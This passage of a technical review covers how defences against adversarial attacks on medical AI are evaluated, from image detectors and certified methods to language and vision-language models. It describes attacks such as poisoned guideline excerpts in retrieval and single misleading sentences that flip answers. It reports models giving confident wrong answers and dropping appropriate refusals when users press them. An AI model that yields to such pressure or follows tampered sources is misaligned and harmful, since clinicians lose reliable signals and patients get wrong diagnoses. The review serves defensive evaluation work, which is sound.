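Many of the attacks also assumed white-box access, which an outsider would struggle to get from a hospital or a vendor. Attacks that used substitute networks instead were weaker but still worked. Those substitutes gave the attacker an advantage, though. Carlini and Wagner trained theirs on data from the same dataset as the target's, and Yao's group assumed that the attacker knew the architecture. Judging from the transfer tests by Bortsova and colleagues, a vendor that keeps its architecture and training data private may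 gain some protection, at least until someone leaks them.

The objection that the evidence comes from everyday photographs is harder to answer. Yao and colleagues tested detectors attached to a single diagnostic network, with dropout as the only ensemble-type score, and the attacks on separately trained ensembles all used photographs, digits or letters. None of these experiments measured how many cases an ensemble of diagnostic networks still refers when an attacker targets its disagreement score. Medical ensembles would plausibly be no harder to evade, because their internal features seem easier to manipulate and a two-class task has only one wrong label for the members to agree on. However, five members with different architectures and different training patients would force the attacker to change the image more than a single network would, and these studies don't measure whether a clinician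 could see the change.

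## What would show that a detector survives an adaptive attack?

Many of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner, Yao's group and others defeated had looked reliable until someone deliberately attacked them. A new detector will look reliable too if nobody has attacked it properly, and even if an attack fails, a stronger attack may exist. Researchers can make the test hard enough that surviving it is evidence of robustness, or they can prove that no change to the input within a given limit produces a wrong answer that the detector accepts.

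### Setting up the test

A tester should set the referral threshold before attacking the system, using only untampered scans. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) sets it so that the system refers at most 1% of correctly classified untampered images. A threshold tuned on attacked images may work only for those attacks, and a hospital has no examples of the attack it will face.

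The tester also has to state the attacker's budget and knowledge. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) separates knowledge of the diagnostic model from knowledge of the detector. Some attackers don't know that a detector exists. Others know what kind of detector it is and which features it uses, but have to estimate the rest. An attacker with perfect knowledge has the detector's architecture, training data and outputs. A claim of safety should hold against an attacker with perfect knowledge, because a detector that depends on secrecy stops working once someone leaks the details.

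The attack should target the whole system: the networks, the rule that combines them, the uncertainty score and the threshold. For an ensemble that refers cases by disagreement, the attacker should push all members towards the same wrong class and continue after the label changes, until the system accepts the answer. Stutz's group attacked a single network that refers cases by confidence, so they searched for the change that gives any wrong class *k* the highest possible confidence *f*ₖ:

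$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\max_{k\neq y}\; f_k(x+\delta)$$

They ran seven attacks, some from as many as 50 random starting points, and for each image kept only the most confident wrong answer from any attack. On photographs of house numbers, the best single attack produced an error rate of 23.6% for the network they had designed, but pooling the attacks raised it to 39.1%. Using only that one attack would have greatly overstated the network's safety.

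A defence can also appear strong because it hides the gradients an attacker would use. If a system rounds its inputs, for example, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero even when a slightly larger change would produce a wrong label. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 networks on small everyday photographs. Under attack, one network's uncertainty moved less than half as much as that of the next best. The paper marks this result as unreliable because networks of that design tend to hide their gradients. The most damaging known attack on that network's labels had come from a different network.

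Some checks for hidden gradients work on any defence. A black-box attack should never beat a white-box attack, since an attacker who has the parameters could run the black-box attack too. A larger perturbation budget should not help the defence either, though it seemed to in Gabriel and Yusuf's X-ray test. With an unlimited budget, an attacker can replace the scan with another patient's, so any detector that accepts ordinary scans must fail.

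*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) describes a detector that fails this last check. Its developers reported that it caught at least 95% of adaptive attacks on handwritten digits, with false alarms on up to 20% of untampered digits. But their test let attacks change each image by much more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker could have turned a 3 into a genuine 8 within that limit, so the attack in the test must have been weak.

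### Robust accuracy with referral

Tramèr's measure of success combines the diagnosis and the referral rule. Let *F*(*x*) be the system's output, either a label or "refer". A test case counts as a success only if the system labels the untampered scan correctly and no permitted change makes it accept a wrong label. The robust accuracy with referral is the share of the *N* test cases that succeed:

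$$A(\epsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[F(x_n)=y_n \text{ and } F(x_n+\delta)\in\{y_n,\text{refer}\}\text{ for all } \lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon\big]$$

The symbol 𝟙 is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose a system reads 1,000 untampered scans, refers 30 and mislabels 50. Of the other 920, the attacker can alter 220 so that the system accepts a wrong label. The robust accuracy with referral is 700 out of 1,000, or 70%. A system that refers every scan scores zero, because it never labels an untampered scan.

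Stutz and colleagues use a related error rate. They take the images for which the system accepts at least one permitted version, and report the share for which it accepts a version it misclassifies.

An AUROC against a fixed set of attacks can't replace either measure. Two detectors can both have an AUROC of 0.90 but catch very different shares of attacks at a false alarm rate of 1%. If the first ranks 90% of attacked scans as more suspicious than every untampered scan, and the other 10% as less suspicious than every untampered scan, it catches 90% of the attacks. If the second ranks every attacked scan above 90% of the untampered scans but below the remaining 10%, it catches none. Stutz's group left out the AUROC because most of the thresholds it averages over would cause more false alarms than anyone would accept.

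The AUROC also describes only the attacked images in the test, whereas robust accuracy depends on the worst permitted change to each scan. Tramèr found that a single AUROC gives no useful bound on robust accuracy. If a paper reports a false alarm rate and a miss rate at one threshold, he adds them to the ordinary error rate:

$$1-A(\epsilon)\;\le\;\text{false alarm rate}+\text{miss rate}+\text{ordinary error rate}$$

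The sum may count some cases twice, so the robust accuracy the developers are claiming may be higher than the bound. The bound also depends on the miss rate being accurate, so if the attacks in the paper were weak, the evidence for the claim is weak too.

### Testing the claim that nobody can craft an adaptive attack

This claim comes from *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, the study of the noise-based detector for radiology images. The study meets some of the conditions above. It sets the automatic threshold at twice the standard deviation of the changes that noise causes in untampered images, and it reports false alarms. It states a budget of at most 0.01 for three of its four attacks.

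The choice of noise level is more doubtful, because a hospital would have to choose one without knowing which attack it would face. The researchers picked the level, between 0.02 and 0.05, that worked best for each network and type of image. For DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that flips the label, the best level was 0.01.

The main problem is that all four attackers had the diagnostic network's parameters but zero knowledge of the detector. An adaptive attacker could draw *K* samples of noise ηₖ in the same way as the detector and look for one change that produces the wrong label *t* under all of them:

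$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}L\big(f(x+\delta+\eta_k),\,t\big)$$

If the network gives the wrong label confidently with and without noise, the prediction hardly changes and the detector doesn't flag the image. Carlini and Wagner beat the dropout detector in a similar way. The attack may not succeed within a budget of 0.01, but no one can call it impossible without trying it. The researchers concede that their method would be less resistant to an attacker who pastes a patch into the image, though they expect a person to notice the patch on a radiology image.

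### How a detector can be turned into a classifier

Tramèr offers a way to question such claims without attacking the detector. He proved that a detector robust at a distance ε can be turned, without further training, into a classifier that is robust at ε/2 and has no referral option.

The classifier receives a scan that an attacker has moved by at most ε/2 from the original. If the detector accepts the scan, the classifier outputs the detector's label. If the detector refers it, the classifier searches all the scans within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and outputs the detector's label for that scan. If no such scan exists, it guesses.

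This works for any original scan on which the detector is robust at ε. Every scan in the search is within ε/2 of the received scan, which is within ε/2 of the original. By the triangle inequality, every scan in the search is within ε of the original, so the detector either refers it or labels it correctly. The search always finds a scan the detector accepts, because the original is accepted and is within ε/2 of the received scan. The classifier therefore outputs the correct label. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

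The proof covers every detector, including any confidence-aware ensemble. Referral can therefore at most double the perturbation budget a system withstands, compared with the best possible classifier that has to answer every case. Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε, though this detector may refer more untampered scans.

The construction is useful for checking claims about detectors, but it isn't a practical classifier because the search would take impossibly long on a real scan. If a detector implies a classifier far better than any researchers have built, either its developers have unknowingly made a breakthrough or their tests were too weak.

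Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier more accurate than the best he knew of. One claim implied 75% accuracy on small photographs from CIFAR-10 at a total distance of 1.45, where the best classifier reached 30%. The gap was smaller for Feinman's dropout detector, at 43% against 36%. Most of the developers had tested only fixed attacks, and other researchers had already broken several of the detectors.

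The check assumes that unlimited computing time at diagnosis wouldn't make robust classification much easier. If it did, as Tramèr acknowledges it might, a very good detector might exist even though no fast classifier matches it. He knows of no method that uses computing time in this way, and cites evidence that robust classification is limited by a shortage of training data, which his construction doesn't add to. Certified defences, whose robustness is mathematically proven, fit his theory closely. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier had a robust accuracy of 39% at a budget of 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255.

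The same calculation applies to the radiology detector. For one network on chest X-rays, ordinary errors were 6%, false alarms 2.9% and missed PGD attacks 0.7%. These add up to 9.6%, so the claimed robust accuracy with referral is at least 90.4% at a budget of 0.01. That implies a classifier with the same accuracy at half that budget, 0.005. Such a classifier would be a large improvement on ordinary networks like the ones Ma's group attacked, which got almost every scan wrong at 0.004. But 0.005 is a small budget, and adversarial training might achieve a similar accuracy. Without a well-tested robust classifier of the same X-rays for comparison, the calculation is a reason to doubt the claim but doesn't refute it.

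### Training for low confidence under attack

Stutz and colleagues tested their own method, confidence-calibrated adversarial training, much more severely. Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to give the correct label with high confidence for changes within the training budget, but not for larger ones, so an attacker can often succeed by slightly exceeding that budget. Their method teaches the network to become less confident as the change grows, so that a referral rule can catch the attacked images.

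Half of the images in each training batch are untampered, with their usual labels. The program alters the other half to give a wrong class the highest possible confidence. The network then has to match a mixture of the correct label and equal probabilities for all *K* classes:

$$\text{target}=\lambda\cdot\text{correct label}+(1-\lambda)\cdot\tfrac{1}{K},\qquad \lambda=\Big(1-\min\big(1,\tfrac{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty}{\epsilon}\big)\Big)^{10}$$

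In a two-class task, the target confidence in the correct diagnosis is 100% for an untampered scan, 67% for a change of one tenth of the training budget, and almost exactly 50% for a change of half the budget. Stutz's group expected the network's confidence to stay near 50% beyond the training budget, since there is no reason for it to rise again.

The table gives their error rates among accepted images, in percent. The budget in training was 0.03. The distance detector, which flags images whose internal features are far from the average, used a different network.

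| | House numbers, untampered | Budget 0.03 | Budget 0.06 | CIFAR-10, untampered | Budget 0.03 | Budget 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.6 | 99.9 | 100 | 7.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Distance detector | 2.2 | 73.0 | 79.5 | 4.9 | 94.1 | 95.3 |
| Adversarial training | 2.5 | 56.0 | 88.4 | 15.5 | 62.7 | 93.7 |
| Confidence-calibrated | 2.1 | 39.1 | 53.1 | 6.7 | 68.4 | 92.4 |

On house numbers, the new method did best under attack at both budgets. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, it did slightly worse than ordinary adversarial training at the budget used in training, but it made less than half as many errors on untampered images. Its advantage was clearest against types of attack not used in training. When the attacker could change a few pixels a lot, as long as the total length of the change stayed below 2, the new method's error rate on CIFAR-10 was 52.2%, compared with 98.4%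 for adversarial training.

These results are more credible than a detection rate near 100%, partly because they are more modest. An error rate of 68.4% on CIFAR-10 corresponds to a robust accuracy with referral of roughly 30%. Tramèr gives about 79% for the best classifier at about half that budget, so this result is far below what his theory allows. The method is also far from solving the problem, since an attacker who knew about the referral rule could still get a wrong answer accepted for about two thirds of the CIFAR-10 images.

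The experiments tested one network at a time on digits, house numbers and everyday photographs. A developer could train every member of a medical ensemble this way, but these results don't show whether the members' confidence would fall together when an attacker targets all of them.

### Adversarial training against attacks on uncertainty

Ordinary adversarial training may protect the confidence score as well as the label. Ledda and colleagues measured this on the 15 CIFAR-10 networks mentioned above and on eight networks for ImageNet photographs, all of which had gone through some form of adversarial training. For each image, they searched for the permitted changes that gave the highest and the lowest entropy. They call the difference between the two the uncertainty span:

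$$\text{span}(x)=\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}H\big(f(x+\delta)\big)-\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}H\big(f(x+\delta)\big)$$

A narrow span leaves an attacker little room either to hide a doubtful case or to flood the referral queue with easy ones.

The protection against flooding is easy to explain for two classes. Entropy is highest at the boundary between them, so a network that stops an attacker from reaching the boundary also stops the attacker from reaching maximum uncertainty. For attacks that raise confidence, the researchers argue that adversarial training makes a network less confident to begin with. Let *z* be the true probability of a diagnosis and β the amount by which an attacker can shift the network's output. In their simplified two-class model, the training loss is lowest when the network outputs

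$$\alpha = z-\beta\,(2z-1).$$

If *z* is 0.95 and β is 0.10, the network outputs 0.86. An attacker who wants 95% confidence must therefore raise the output further. This argument is weaker than the one about flooding, because a large enough change can still reach the threshold from a lower starting point.

At a budget of 8/255, the average span on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.34 to 0.92 nats, excluding the network with hidden gradients. The maximum possible entropy with ten classes is 2.30 nats. After attacks that raised confidence, most of the CIFAR-10 networks and half of the ImageNet networks were still underconfident on average.

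However, a narrow span doesn't make a score useful for referral. Model A, which gave every scan a confidence of 0.95, would have a span of zero, but no threshold could separate its errors from its correct diagnoses. In a test more relevant to referral, the group mixed familiar images with images of ten unfamiliar classes and altered the unfamiliar ones to raise confidence. Before the attack, entropy separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84 across six networks. With an attack budget of 8/255, the AUROC fell to between 0.64 and 0.68 for five networks and to 0.35, which is worse than chance, for the sixth. Networks without adversarial training did worse in Ledda's earlier study, so the training usually helps, but a hospital would have to check its own network.

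The study covers entropy in single networks. Ledda and colleagues left disagreement to future work because few adversarially trained models provide it.

### Randomised smoothing and its certificate

Even a severe test covers only the attacks that the tester tried. Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that holds for every attack within a certain distance. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible version of this guarantee for Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. The method makes many noisy copies of a scan, runs one network *f* on all of them, and outputs the most common label:

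$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\;P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel. If the most common class has a probability of at least *p*_A, and every other class has at most *p*_B, no change shorter than *R* can alter the output:

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

The length of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

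The guarantee works because a small change to the scan moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds overlap so much that the share of votes for a class can fall only by a limited amount, whatever the network does. With two classes, the share after a change of length ‖δ‖₂ is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). Suppose that σ is 0.25 and "benign" gets 99% of the votes. After a change of length 0.25, it still gets at least 91%. It can't fall to 50% until the length reaches

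$$R=\frac{0.25}{2}(2.33+2.33)\approx 0.58.$$

The certified radius is small compared with the attacks in earlier sections, which change every pixel. A change of 0.02 to each pixel of a 224 by 224 greyscale image has a length of 0.02 × 224 = 4.48, almost eight times the certified radius. If the attacker spreads a change evenly over the image, the certificate covers only 0.0026 per pixel, about two thirds of one brightness level. An attack outside the radius might still fail, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that it will.

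More noise gives a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen's group certified correct answers for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. The number of noisy copies also limits the radius. With 100,000 copies all given the same label, and 99.9% confidence in the estimate, the largest radius is about 3.8σ. Covering a length of 4.48 would therefore require noise of about 1.2 per pixel on images with brightness from 0 to 1. Higher resolution doesn't obviously help. A larger image can tolerate more noise, as Cohen and colleagues point out, but changing every pixel by 0.02 also produces a longer change.

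The same formula gives only a rough comparison for the radiology detector, which uses noise differently. The detector's usual noise level was 0.03. If 99% of noisy copies had the correct label, the certified radius would be 0.07. Changing every pixel of a 224-by-224 image by 0.01 produces a change of length 2.24, far outside that radius. The theorem is therefore no reason to believe that such weak noise would stop every attack within the researchers' budget.

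Under smoothing's own referral rule, the system runs a limited number of noisy copies and abstains unless a statistical test shows that one class is clearly ahead. The tester sets the probability of returning a label other than the true majority label, for example at 0.1%. If the smoothed system is right about the original scan, an attacker within the certified radius can therefore cause an abstention but almost never an accepted wrong label. If the system is wrong about the original scan, the certificate applies equally to that wrong label.

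Cohen's system abstained on 12% of ordinary ImageNet photographs when it used 100 copies per image, and on 1% when it used 10,000. An attacker can raise the abstention rate by choosing a change, just inside the radius, that leaves the top two classes almost tied, which would overload a hospital's referral queue. Certification was also slow, taking 110 seconds per image on the hardware of the time, compared with 0.15 seconds for a prediction with 100 copies.

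### Robust conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible diagnoses and guarantees how often the set includes the true one. A hospital could accept a set with one diagnosis and refer the case if the set has several.

To set up conformal prediction, a developer takes scans with known diagnoses and records a score *s*(*x*, *y*) for each true diagnosis, such as the network's softmax probability. Suppose the true diagnosis scored at least 0.15 on 90% of these scans. For a new scan, the system returns every diagnosis that scores at least 0.15. If the new scans come from the same source as the old ones, the returned set will include the true diagnosis for at least 90% of patients, apart from a small correction for the number of scans. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) stresses that this holds even if the network is poor, although a poor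 network returns larger sets.

An attacker can break the guarantee by lowering the true diagnosis's score until that diagnosis drops out of the set. The paper shows that changes too small to see can drastically reduce how often the sets include the true label. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) reports that the ordinary guarantee fails under PGD on CIFAR-10, while robust versions maintain it for perturbations within their certified radius.

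Robust conformal prediction allows for the possibility that someone has altered the scan. With *q* as the threshold, it includes every diagnosis that could have passed on some scan within the budget of the one received, *x̃*:

$$\bar{C}(\tilde{x})=\Big\{y:\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}s(\tilde{x}+\delta,\,y)\ge q\Big\}$$

The original scan is within the budget of the received one, so if the true diagnosis would have passed on the original, it must be in the robust set. Nobody can calculate the maximum exactly for a large network, so researchers use a provable bound on it. Gendler and colleagues obtained one from randomised smoothing in 2022, according to *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025). *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) instead uses networks whose outputs change only at a limited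 rate as the input changes. Bounds from Gaussian smoothing cover changes up to a certain total length, so they have the same difficulty with attacks that alter every pixel.

Robust sets are larger than ordinary ones. Suppose that a network gives three diagnoses probabilities of 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08. With a threshold of 0.15, the ordinary set contains only the first. If an attacker can shift each probability by up to 0.05, the robust set also contains the second, because its probability could have been 0.17 before the attack. With a shift of up to 0.10, the robust set contains all three. In a two-class task, a set with more than one diagnosis contains both "benign" and "malignant", so it gives the clinician no information. Yan and colleagues developed methods in 2024 that make the sets considerably smaller while keeping the guarantee, and later work has pursued the same goal.

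Coverage of 90% also allows more than 10% of the accepted answers to be wrong. Suppose that half of 100 patients get a set with both diagnoses, which always includes the true one. All ten permitted misses could then fall among the 50 patients with a single diagnosis, so 20% of the cases that no clinician reviews would be wrong. A hospital that wants to limit silent failures therefore has to measure the error rate among single-diagnosis sets separately.

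Attackers can also aim to make the sets larger. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes such an attack, which works without knowing the defender's chosen coverage level. Robust conformal prediction doesn't prevent it. Its guarantee limits how often an attacker within the budget can remove the true diagnosis from the set, but the attacker can still add wrong diagnoses and send the case to a clinician.

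## Do these findings carry over to language and vision-language models?

A language model answers questions in text, and a vision-language model can also take images as input. A doctor could give a vision-language model a chest X-ray, the patient's notes and a question, and get a diagnosis with an explanation. The networks in the earlier sections choose from a fixed list of labels, and their softmax output gives each label a confidence. A written answer comes with no such score, so developers have to construct one.

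An attacker also has more to tamper with. Changes to pixels remain a threat. *When Background Matters* (2026) presents a transferable attack on medical vision-language models, and in its examples the model still names the right type of scan but gets key clinical terms wrong. The attacker could also reword the question, add false details to the patient's notes or alter a guideline that the model looks up. A perturbation budget doesn't describe these changes well, because deleting the word "not" from a drug warning is a tiny edit with a large effect. Randomised smoothing certificates that cover pixel changes up to a certain size don't apply to such an edit.

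### Confidence scores for written answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a probability. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" can serve as the confidence in answer B, much as in an ordinary classifier. Confidence in a longer answer is harder to measure. If each of 20 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole sentence has a probability of 0.12, and much of that uncertainty may be about the wording rather than the diagnosis.

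Developers can also ask the model to state its confidence, for example on a scale from 1 to 10. They can do this even when the vendor keeps the token probabilities private. But the model generates this number as text, so it need not match the probabilities behind the diagnosis.

Another option is to ask the model the same question several times, group the answers by meaning, and measure how often they agree. Suppose that four of ten answers are "pulmonary embolism", three are "PE", two are "a blood clot in the lung" and one is "pneumonia". The entropy is 1.28 nats if each wording counts as a different answer, which would suggest serious doubt. It falls to 0.33 nats when the answers are grouped by meaning, because nine of the ten agree. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists token probabilities, entropy, repeated answers and questioning by a second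 model among the existing checks on these models.

### Stated confidence on ordinary radiology cases

RadLE 2.0 (July 2026), the second version of the benchmark Radiology's Last Exam, tests stated confidence directly. The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India gave 200 cases to 16 models and compared them with a panel of radiologists. The models rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know". The lab has announced a full paper, and The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes the first results.

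A right answer with high confidence earns full points, a wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. The maximum is 2,000 points, or 10 per case. If a fully confident answer has a probability *p* of being right, its average score is

$$10p-10(1-p)=10\,(2p-1),$$

which is positive only when *p* is above one half. A model with a 40% chance of being right loses two points on average by guessing boldly.

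The radiologists scored 988.7 points, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy of the models, nearly matching the radiologists', but scored at least 230 points less than they did. Much of that gap probably comes from confident wrong answers where a radiologist would have hedged or passed. Open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) and models trained specifically for medicine did worse. Many of them attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence.

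Accuracy has risen quickly. On the first version of the benchmark, the best model in September 2025 got about 30% of the cases right. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported 51% for Gemini 3.0 Pro, compared with 45% for trainees and 83% for qualified radiologists.

Stated confidence is of little use for referral if a model gives a high score to nearly everything. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (Shin, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now well behind the best models available, on 2,000 simulated patient questions about 200 radiology reports. Each model answered every question twice, once with details about the patient and once without. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the 12,000 answers and agreed with individual radiologists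 on about 89% of a sample.

The models stated a confidence of at least 8 out of 10 for 129 (88.4%) of the 146 worst errors, which were those with clinically significant misinformation. (The abstract counts 131 worst errors, but the figures for the three models add up to 146.) The models were slightly less confident when making these errors than they were overall. The published error rates imply that GPT-4o mini and Grok stated a confidence of at least 8 for about 99% of all their answers, and Claude for about 97%.

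A referral threshold of 8 would therefore have sent very few answers to a clinician and caught only 17 of the 146 worst errors. For Claude, it would have caught 10 of the 26 worst errors while referring only about 3% of answers, but for Grok it would have caught none of the seven. Across all grades of answer, the correlation between confidence and quality was at most 0.124.

The answers also changed with details that shouldn't have mattered. When Shin and colleagues added the patient's age, sex, race and insurance, 317 of 6,000 answers went from fully correct to something worse. In one case, a model given the patient's age, 87, reported a rib fracture that wasn't in the radiology report. Many other answers must have improved, because the overall odds of an inadequate answer rose by only 11%.

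### When the image doesn't support the question

Someone may ask about a mass in the left lung when the scan shows none, or attach the wrong scan. *MedVIGIL* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models recognise when the evidence no longer supports an answer, in which case the safe response is to refuse. It used 300 cases from four public collections, and four radiologists supervised the work. The abstract lists four kinds of alteration: a false premise in the question, a change of wording, a rewrite that can be answered from general knowledge, and damage to the relevant part of the image. This produced 2,556 multiple-choice probes.

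The researchers use "silent failure" to mean a fluent answer given when the model should have refused, however confident it was. According to PulseAugur's *New MedVIGIL benchmark tests medical AI's trustworthiness*, a machine-written summary, Claude Opus 4.7 was the best model, with a combined score of 69.2, compared with 83.3 for an independent radiologist. A combined score doesn't show how many unsafe answers the model gave or whether a confidence threshold would have caught them.

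Models can often answer without the image because they have learned which answers tend to follow which questions. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) gives the example of a phrasing that almost always goes with "yes" in collections of chest X-rays. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Med-R2*, also found that models rely heavily on correct prompts to guess the answer. Models trained on similar collections may share these habits, so an ensemble could agree on an answer that none of its models had based on the scan. *Answer, Clarify, or Abstain* reports that medical vision-language models gave confident wrong answers when the image was corrupted, the text was noisy or the two didn't match.

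### Altered guidelines

Some clinical systems let a language model look up a guideline before it answers, which is supposed to keep it from inventing facts. In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when one of the sources is false. They wrote 500 emergency and inpatient cases and paired a genuine guideline excerpt with a copy that had one harmful or misleading change. Each of 21 models was given both in random order and had to choose the more trustworthy one.

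The models chose correctly in 59.4% of 10,500 decisions, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They did worst when the change removed a drug warning, choosing the altered version 61.7% of the time. In about two thirds of the wrong choices, the model's explanation treated the two excerpts as equivalent.

Mean stated confidence was 0.747 for right choices and 0.654 for wrong ones. Given the spread of scores, this difference corresponds to a failure AUROC of very roughly 0.6, only a little better than chance. Confidence was at least 0.90 on 35.5% of the wrong choices according to the results section, though the discussion gives 44.3%. A hospital that referred everything below 0.90 would therefore still have accepted more than a third of the wrong choices. For GPT-4.1 nano, 85.1% of wrong choices had confidence of at least 0.90.

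The order of the excerpts mattered more than the choice of model. The models picked the first excerpt about 73% of the time. They were right in 82.3% of decisions when the genuine excerpt came first, but in only 36.7% when the altered one did. An attacker who could push a false guideline to the top of the search results would therefore mislead the models much more often, without making the guideline any more convincing.

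### One misleading sentence

An attacker may be able to mislead a language model without using false information. In *The One-Pixel of Reasoning*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 18 language models 1,000 biomedical research questions with the evidence needed to answer them. They then kept the original evidence and added one sentence designed to be true to it but to make the right conclusion look unjustified, for instance by stressing a real limitation of the study.

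The attack tried up to ten sentences per question, one at a time, and succeeded if any of them changed a right answer to a wrong one. On average, it reversed 57.8% of the right answers from proprietary models and 66.8% of those from open-weight models. Of these reversals, 48.6% and 46.3%, respectively, came with a stated confidence of at least 0.8. Multiplying the two rates for each model gives the share of its right answers that became confident errors, which varies greatly between models.

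| Model | Right answers reversed | Reversals with confidence of 0.8 or more | Right answers that became confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 58.2% | 10.1% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 66.3% | 9.8% | 6% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 47.6% | 65.1% | 31% |
| Phi-4, reasoning version | 63.4% | 85.7% | 54% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 59.6% | 100% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 93.7% | 76.6% | 72% |

The sentence changed Phi-4-mini's answers about as often as GPT-5.6-luna's, but a confidence threshold of 0.8 would refer nine in ten of Phi-4-mini's reversals and none of GPT-5.6-luna's. This doesn't make Phi-4-mini a safe choice, because if its stated confidence is also low on ordinary questions, the same threshold would refer most of those too.

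In a smaller test on medical and computer-code questions, with up to three attempts each, the misleading sentences changed the answer 26.5 percentage points more often than neutral restatements of the evidence, so the reversals are not just random. The attack stopped at the first sentence that changed the answer, regardless of the model's confidence. An attacker who knew about a referral rule could keep trying until the model gave a wrong answer with high confidence.

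### Asking one model several times

When a model is asked the same question repeatedly, every answer comes from the same parameters, so the answers don't form an ensemble. Suppose a model gives "benign" a probability of 0.70 and "malignant" 0.30. With ordinary random sampling, about seven of ten answers will be "benign". The other three reflect the 30% probability already in the model's output, not how a differently trained model would classify the case. Because the probabilities are the same on every run, the disagreement under the earlier formula is zero. Monte Carlo dropout is different because it changes the network on every run.

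A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so all ten answers will normally be "benign" and their agreement means very little. At any temperature, an attack that raises the probability of a wrong answer to 0.98 will make nearly all the repeated answers agree on it.

In *Conviction Without Evidence*, Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026) used 60 questions from the Italian state examination for doctors, each with a medical image, and replaced the image with a blank one in half of the runs. Over ten repetitions at a temperature of zero, a leading vision-language model answered 38 of the questions correctly every time, with or without the image. It had reached the diagnosis from the text. Although these answers were correct, their perfect agreement across repetitions didn't reveal that the image was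 missing.

The researchers then challenged the model's answers, thinking it might be less likely to change a diagnosis when it had been given real evidence. The table shows how often the first challenge changed the answer.

| Challenge | Real image | Blank image |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 62.5% | 51.8% |
| A false claim that three specialists disagree | 94.4% | 98.1% |

Neither challenge revealed which answers had been given without an image. A second model changed far fewer of its answers in response to the false claim, but its rates with the image (34.2%) and without it (36.8%) were also almost equal.

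Refusals held up no better. With a blank image, the first model flagged the problem on 35 of the 60 questions but answered 29 of those anyway. It declined to answer only six questions in one run and four in another, and it abandoned all of these refusals under repeated challenges. If a hospital relies on the model's refusal to trigger referral, a persistent user can prevent the referral by pressing the model until it answers.

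Asking again is more informative when something about the question changes, as in test-time augmentation. In the altered-guidelines study, the average model chose the altered excerpt 63.3% of the time when it came first and 17.7% when it came second. By a rough calculation, if a hospital asked twice, swapping the order, and accepted only consistent choices, the model would choose the altered excerpt both times in at most 17.7% of cases. But at least 45.6% of cases would get inconsistent choices and go to a clinician. Omar and colleagues didn't test this or any other remedy.

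### Consulting different models

A panel of different models can disagree in ways that repeated answers from one model can't. But its members may have been trained on much of the same text, and they are usually given the same evidence, so an attack that tampers with that evidence reaches all of them.

Hu and colleagues tested their attack using one sentence chosen without access to the target model's answers. It still reversed between 26.8% and 56.7% of the correct medical answers from ten models. They don't report how often the same sentence made several models get the same question wrong, which would determine whether disagreement among a panel of models reveals the attack.

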